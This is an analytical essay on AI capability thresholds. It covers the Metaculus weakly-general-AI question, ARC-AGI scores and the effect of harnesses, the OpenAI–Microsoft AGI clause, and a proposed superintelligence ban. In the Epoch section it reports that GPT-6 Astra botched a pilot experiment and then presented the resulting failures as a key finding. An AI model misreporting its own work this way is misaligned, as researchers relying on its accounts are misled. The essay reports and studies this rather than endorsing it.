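If each test has its own shortcut, an obvious remedy is to require several tests at once. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), one of the best-known questions on Metaculus, does this. Anthony wanted to narrow the range of forecasts in expert surveys, where estimates of when general AI would arrive differed by many decades. He defined a "weakly general" system by four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020)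 reproduces an early wording. The last column below shows which system Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited with passing each test in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Component | Requirement | Credited system |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | GPT-4.5 |
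| Winograd schemas | At least 90% on a robust set, such as WinoGrande | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics, a US college entrance exam | Match the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | None |

A single system has to pass all four tests. It must also be "unified", which means, for example, that it can explain its answers in the exam or describe what it is doing in the game. This excludes a collection of specialist programs. Mollick credited three different models with passing three of the tests, so his count does not show that three-quarters of the question is settled. A single 2026 model might well pass the same three tests, but somebody would have to demonstrate it.

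Bundling tests makes a false pass less likely, but it helps less when one method can pass several of them. Suppose a system without general ability has a one in five chance of passing each test. If those chances were independent, it would pass all four with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. But a model can learn conversation, pronouns and exam mathematics from text, so one method may succeed at all three. In the extreme case, where a system passes either all three or none, the probability of passing all four tests rises to 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 25. The video game then provides most of the protection against a false pass. A hundred hours of play is about 21.6 million frames, and MEME, the fast learner among the Atari programs, took up to 390 million frames to reach the human baseline across the 57 games.

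A bundled test also has the faults of its parts. The author asked for a "robust" set of schemas and suggested WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences that its makers wrote with the help of paid online workers and filtered to remove unwanted clues. Kocijan and colleagues say that its schemas are often flawed and fall far short of Levesque's rules. To prevent contamination, the early wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the web has probably exceeded that limit, and outsiders cannot check because developers rarely publish what their training data contains.

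The Turing component used a Loebner Prize medal as its standard, but the prize had held its last contest before the question opened in January 2020, so no system could ever win the medal. The question could still be resolved because the phrase "of the type that would win" allowed a similar test to take the prize's place. Without that phrase, it would have had the same problem as a narrower question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which depended on the prize itself and eventually resolved as "Ambiguous".

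The looser wording kept the main question open but left people to argue about what type of test would have won the Loebner Silver Prize. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* ranks the Turing test as the hardest of the four components, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. Mollick was satisfied with GPT-4.5's performance in five-minute chats with students and paid volunteers. A determined judge could also expose a commercial chatbot by requesting something its developer forbids, but this would reveal the developer's policy and give little evidence about the model's ability. Another question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to forecasts by December 2024, but nobody had yet decided the answer.

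The bundle's author and two AI experts of his choosing would settle disputes by majority vote, and a developer's "confident credible statement" that its system met the criteria could replace a public demonstration. These rules are sensible for a forecasting question, because forecasters need an answer eventually, the stakes are low, and a developer has every reason to announce a success. The author also claimed only "weak" generality, so the objection that the four tests do not add up to human intelligence does not apply to his claim.

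The same rules would work badly as a trigger for safeguards. A developer facing new restrictions would have little reason to make the confident statement, or to spend money teaching its model an old Atari game. Requiring all four tests also creates more opportunities for delay. If a capable system had an independent 80% chance of getting a proper trial on each test within a given year, the chance of all four trials taking place that year would be 41%.

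The question was still open in the second half of 2026. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general system was 17 October 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to 23 June 2028, and later that year it was 3 September 2027, with about 1,800 people forecasting. AI models improved throughout that period, so these shifts probably reflected doubts about how the question would resolve as much as views about what AI could do. A law that adopted the question's wording in 2020 would not yet have taken effect, and a model could have had the abilities the law was meant to cover long before anyone tested it on Montezuma's Revenge.

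## What counts as the system being tested: the ARC-AGI series

The Metaculus question requires one "unified" system to pass all four tests, but a language model never takes a test on its own. It receives text or images and returns text. To play Montezuma's Revenge, it needs other software, called a *harness*, to show it the screen, pass its moves to the game and decide how much of the earlier play it sees before each move. Changing the harness can turn a failure into a pass even if the model stays the same.

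The best evidence of this comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that Chollet began in 2019. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the latest version with one harness and 99.9% with another. Anyone who used a score on the test as a threshold would have to decide which result counted.

### Skill, knowledge and practice

François Chollet, a Google engineer at the time, defined intelligence in his 2019 paper as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His formula compares the skill a system gains with what it needed in order to gain it. In simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches a given level of skill,

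intelligence = average of [ difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

where a task is more difficult the less it resembles anything the system has practised. If two programs reach club level at a new board game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent on this definition. Agent57, with its 41 years of skiing, would rate poorly.

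Nobody can put exact numbers on a real system's prior knowledge. Chollet therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that keeps both terms on the bottom of the fraction small. Each puzzle has its own rule, comes with only a few examples and requires no knowledge beyond basics such as symmetry and the idea of an object. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and does the same to a new grid. A program receives the colours as numbers. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, where 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow:

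```
Example 1       Example 2       Test
0 3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0 0       3 3 3 0 3 3 3
0 3 0 3 0       3 0 0 0 0       3 0 3 0 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0 0       3 3 3 0 3 3 3

becomes         becomes         becomes
0 3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0 0       ?
0 3 4 3 0       3 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0       3 3 3 0 0
```

The rule is to colour yellow any space that green completely encloses. In the test grid, the shape on the left gets a yellow centre, and the one on the right stays as it is because it has a gap. The solver has to produce the whole grid with every cell correct.

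### From brute force to o3

These puzzles are easy for people but were very hard for programs. Two people who tried the secret test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winning program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. Meanwhile, language models were improving on most other tests as developers made them larger, but they still did poorly on this one.

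In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has run the contests since. During that year's contest the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The breakthrough was *test-time training*, in which a program briefly retrains itself on each puzzle's examples before answering. The program that answers therefore differs slightly from the one its developers entered.

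That December the foundation tested OpenAI's o3, an early *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 secret puzzles, at a cost then estimated at about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. At the same price per unit of computing, that would be about $3,400 a puzzle.

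The contest's grand prize required 85%, and o3 scored above or below that depending on how much computing power one counted as part of the system. It still could not have won, because the contest limited computing power and required open-source code. The foundation kept the prize open for an efficient open-source solution, which makes sense if intelligence is defined by efficiency. But a government worried about what o3 could do for a rich customer would have had to use the higher score.

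### ARC-AGI-2 and the grand prize

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The foundation tried them on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved. A puzzle took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 a puzzle. Commercial models scored higher but cost far more. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16 a puzzle. Better software then raised the score and more than halved the cost. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a small company that builds software around other companies' models, scored 54% at $30.57 a puzzle.

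By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Contest systems, which had to run offline on modest hardware, reached a similar score five months later. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on the secret puzzles and that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI grand prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had said that the grand prize would go to the top score in this final year, whatever that score was, so the pass mark no longer decided who won it.

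The leading entries were elaborate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a compressed open language model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, while another process inspected and revised their answers. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

Keeping the test puzzles secret did not stop developers from training models on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), presents evidence that something like this had happened, by accident or design. During a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI uses those codes, but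 the foundation's instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. This is convincing evidence that ARC-AGI material was in the training data, though it doesn't show how much of the score came from it. The report recommends making secret tasks differ in kind from the published ones, a need already evident from one level of a GVGAI game.

### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 with games in place of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in harder levels. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar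 pictures.

Unlike the organisers of earlier contests, the foundation had a practical test for whether two games were different enough. Its developers checked whether one program could solve both games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If each game needs 100 lines of code and a joint solution takes only 90, the games are too similar. The foundation also kept most of the games secret. It published 25 as a demonstration and reserved 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for the contest. It made the secret games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

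For the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This is a far better baseline than the one for Atari, which relied on a single tester. But the foundation's headline claim that "humans score 100%" could mislead readers, because it means only that some people could finish each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

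The scoring explains how both figures can be true. A player's score for a level depends on how many actions it took compared with the human baseline:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

Suppose five of the ten people finish a level, in 14, 17, 20, 31 and 45 actions. The baseline is the median of these, 20. A program that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The foundation stops a program after five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so any program that finishes the level scores at least 4%. The five people who gave up would score nothing, and two of the finishers were slower than the baseline, so the average person would score well below 100%.

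Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. A program that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A program that finishes all five levels but uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. This ranking makes sense if intelligence means efficiency, but anyone who wanted to know which program could finish the game would reverse it.

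A program can also earn extra credit for beating the baseline, which may offset slower levels in the same game. The technical report's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows 132%. The difference is small because no game can count for more than 100%, but lawyers could dispute which limit applies if a legal duty began at a particular score.

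### Two settings and a tripled score

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that the score was still so low, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

They traced much of the trouble to the foundation's harness. A reasoning model produces private reasoning before each reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A single picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the history held about 42 pictures at most.

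OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but its explanation of the cause is specific and fits what came later.

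Chollet accepted part of the criticism. In a statement included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He considered general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every customer and testers report the settings and the cost.

The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways, described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its *standard harness* is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its *Provider Adapter* uses the company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. Nobody outside the company can read the preserved reasoning. The table gives scores on the secret games, and its first three rows use the official harness of the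 time.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the top-ranked model changes with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly on the other.

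With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. It scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A model with its reasoning off has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run without it, because a model that retains what it has learned finishes in fewer moves.

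### Comparisons that mixed the harnesses

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. This exaggerated the progress made in two months. The Next Web admits that its own coverage made this mistake, and gives the correct comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, distinguished between the two setups from the start.

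An earlier comparison involved two models that had played different games and used different harnesses. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI had tested Sol on the public games, which are easier, and the foundation had tested Opus 5 on secret ones.

The foundation's own table could lead readers to make the same error. It lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column. The column contains two kinds of measurement, but a regulator who copied it into a spreadsheet could not tell them apart.

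The claim that Astra reached human level has a similar problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and had in effect reached human parity on the benchmark. Under the scoring rules, a program that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would score at least 92%. The standard run scored 62.7%, so Kamradt's figure cannot describe all of that run. It must come from the adapter run or count only the levels that Astra finished.

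### Which score is the model's?

The standard harness is meant to make the test fair and keep out human help. All the models play under the same conditions, so a difference between their scores more likely reflects a difference between the models. The foundation also wants to know how a system copes with a problem nobody prepared it for. In its technical report, it compares a system taking the test to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time, and argues that a truly general system wouldn't need outside help tailored to the task.

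The foundation had good evidence that scores achieved with such help can mislead. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write code to search its record of past moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and on the others the results were either very good or complete failures. A high score in those experiments partly reflected how well people had anticipated the game.

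This argument is strong against harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3, but much weaker against the adapter. OpenAI developed retained reasoning and compaction for its ordinary products, and they contain no advice about these games. The comparison with a person in the testing centre even supports using the adapter, because that person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. With the standard harness, a model has to predict which parts of its reasoning it will need later and write them down. This skill is useful in work too long for any model's memory, but the human testers didn't have to show it.

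The Next Web objects that the 99.9% score belongs to "an assembled system", whereas the product on sale is a model. The distinction matters less than it seems, since the same article notes that any developer can call the features the adapter uses. The adapter score is the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, provided readers remember that it also depends on note-taking.

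The standard score would not help the managers of the games site, because a cheat will use whatever software works best. Their test should measure the strongest system a cheat could put together. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*, and a threshold for safeguards depends on somebody making that effort. OpenAI looked for the cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the score was embarrassing. It would not have had that reason to look if a low score had spared it a delay.

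### Schema and other outside harnesses

Outsiders got much more out of GPT-5.6 Sol than either the foundation or OpenAI did. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present a harness called Schema. It has the model decide which parts of the screen are objects, then write the rules of the game as a computer program. The model checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far and corrects the program when they disagree. Once the program fits, the model can use it to plan without using up actions in the real game. The model thus builds for itself the kind of forward model that the GVGAI organisers used to supply.

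All three of these scores are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema reached about 99%. The weights of the models did not change.

There are good reasons to discount the Schema scores. Zeng and colleagues reported them without verification by the foundation. They reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. The games were also public, so Schema's designers could study them. The foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which shows how little a score on them can mean. Schema's approach is far more interesting than replaying moves, but its score can't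 establish how well it would do on the secret games.

Other results make it less likely that the gain was a fluke. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. According to its developers, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, scored 99.95% on 25 games with a harness that keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts.

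The 2026 contest provides better evidence because its final scores came from secret games. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours, using an open model on a single graphics processor. Its agents tested guesses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The contest games differ from the ones the foundation uses for commercial models, so these scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. They still show that people with a freely available model, modest hardware and a good harness can do well on games they have never seen.

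If a company's policy is to test its model only once, before release, the result may understate what the model can do later. Outsiders can keep improving the harness, which increases the model's abilities in practice even though its weights stay the same. The company could allow for this by setting a wider safety margin or by repeating the test whenever better harnesses appear.

### What the pass predicts about real work

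The technical report defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency, on average, across all the secret games when seeing them for the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapter, did this on the games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. If reaching this milestone means that a model can learn anything a person can, we would expect such a model to be able to learn an office job.

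Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Six models tried 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested those two and four other models in November, and that none met its standard for employees.

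The models scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

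The second failure is striking because ARC-AGI began as a test of finding a pattern from a few examples. But a grid puzzle has one correct answer, while good style is a matter of judgement. In a game, a player with a wrong theory also finds out quickly, because the next screen doesn't look as expected. Astra got no such feedback in the pilot experiment when it misread its own mistake.

Epoch's test is small and comes from a single employer with high standards, so it is weak evidence about office work in general. Models can also be useful long before they reach 100%. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Still, the results show that passing ARC-AGI-3 does not imply that a model can do a researcher's job unaided.

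In mathematics the test was misleading in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a famous open problem while scoring 7.8%, so a low score did not show that a model lacked powerful abilities. By December the foundation could cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations. According to Faisal, the foundation believes these proofs draw on the same abilities as success in its games: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration.

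The technical report argued in April that reasoning models can automate a field when they already know a lot about it and can check exactly whether an answer is right. That would explain both sets of results, because mathematical proofs meet both conditions, while much of Epoch's work can't be checked exactly. If so, thresholds for AI that speeds up mathematics and for AI that replaces office staff need different indicators, and ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor choice for either.

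OpenAI cited the 99.9% when it declared an "AGI era", but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Their caution is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Success in a few dozen short games is some evidence of that ability, but the games cover a tiny part of "any skill". The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed because no contest entry has come close to a perfect score.

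The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* similarly describes the test's subject as open-ended innovation. Counting moves in a game avoided disputes over what makes an idea new, but the foundation will now have to define this. It describes the recent proofs as the result of working exhaustively through problems that people had already stated formally, while others may consider a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be invention.

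## Thresholds in contracts and laws: AGI, superintelligence and computing power

Until April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the word "AGI" legal force. When OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed that September about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the answer no longer had legal consequences. Lawmakers have tried other approaches. A bill in the US Congress would ban systems with certain traits, and laws in Europe, California and New York apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

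### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Only OpenAI's board could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

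The charter's definition sets a target but gives no indicator for telling when it has been met. The board would have had to decide whether "most" work meant most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether a system could count as outperforming people at a job it had not yet been given. The board would also have had a conflict of interest, since declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from its partner.

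A 2023 agreement reportedly made the test more concrete. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. An accountant can measure profit, but the agreement required only the ability to generate it, which somebody would have to forecast. The test is a poor definition of general intelligence, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a system able to do any job might earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. It made sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its investors what it owed them.

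On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Several terms depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other developers, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
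- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, so Microsoft would lose much less from a declaration of AGI than under the original clause. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it would have nothing to verify until OpenAI chose to declare AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would apply.

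The same agreement contained a different kind of threshold. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were well above what the leading models of the time had used. The companies chose a number for a rule that would apply from the first day and that engineers had to follow.

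In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft jointly stated that the October terms still applied. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that those terms had changed. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

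The companies abandoned the threshold before anyone declared that a system had met it. One reason they gave was greater predictability, which is plausible because neither could plan around payments that a panel's verdict might stop at any time. A verdict would have moved money and rights from one company to the other without requiring either to make a model safer, so the clause was never a safety measure.

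### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to The New Stack, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

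Elsewhere he was blunter, leaving readers to decide for themselves but adding, "I think we're there" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Under the October 2025 contract, OpenAI would have had to declare that it had reached AGI, and the panel would have had to accept or reject that declaration.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. He also objected that ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra had done well, measures only one part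 of intelligence.

Brockman and Walsh could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Brockman stressed how much it could do, such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets at superhuman speed, while Walsh looked for anything it couldn't do. Their approaches match the two ways of scoring a generality benchmark, by the average and by the worst case, and OpenAI's definitions don't specify which to use. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised a similar problem with another of those definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans it referred to, what the AI had to be smarter at, and what tools the AI could use.

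### Two scales for AGI

Two groups of researchers had already tried to answer such questions. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by how well they perform compared with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, with AlphaGo as a virtuoso at one game and ChatGPT as an emerging general system. To reach a level, a general system must meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

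Unlike "human level" on Atari, the levels specify which humans a system is compared with. But Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests should be like without supplying one, so two panels could assign the same model to different levels. The levels have been more useful for stating which systems a plan covers. In its 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind used the fourth level to specify the kind of system it was preparing for.

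*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that definition. Bengio and Marcus, who often disagree about AI, were among the co-authors. The score covers ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%.

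Both models scored about zero at storing new long-term memories. That ability counts for 10% of the total, so a system that was perfect at everything else but could never remember a new colleague's name would score 90% and meet a contract threshold set at that level. If the contract instead used the lowest of the ten scores, GPT-5 would score about zero. The memory score might change if testers allowed a harness that keeps notes for the model.

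People can at least debate and check particular items on a published list of abilities. Either scale would have given the expert panel a better starting point than the charter did. But a government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a total score to which hearing and hacking-related skills might contribute equally, and would do better to test for hacking.

### A ban on listed traits

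On the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill meant to name the dangers directly. Their published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

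They introduced the bill about three weeks later. By then the first definition covered a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This is narrower than the September summary's definition, which a system that only equals people would have met, but it still doesn't specify which humans to compare against or how to count domains.

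The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is more specific. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six, and defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and for a system to modify its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

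The Metaculus question about weakly general AI required one system to pass all four of its tests, which made a false alarm unlikely and a delay likely. A rule that acts on any one trait has the opposite tendency. If tests for six traits each wrongly flag 5% of harmless systems, and their errors are independent, the rule will flag 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of those systems. That error rate may be acceptable when a single trait is enough to cause a catastrophe, as help with a biological weapon might be. It is harder to justify for deception, which is sometimes harmless.

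Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that today's models already have the traits. Its best evidence is that the sponsors stated in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research. People can debate whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" it, without a qualifier such as "greatly".

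Older results support the objection. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by persuading people that it was human, which is deception in the ordinary sense. The small programs that retrain themselves on each ARC puzzle arguably modify their own functions. A court might read the traits more narrowly, but the wording that journalists have reported contains no pass marks, such as how often a system must deceive people or how much help with a weapon counts as "uplift".

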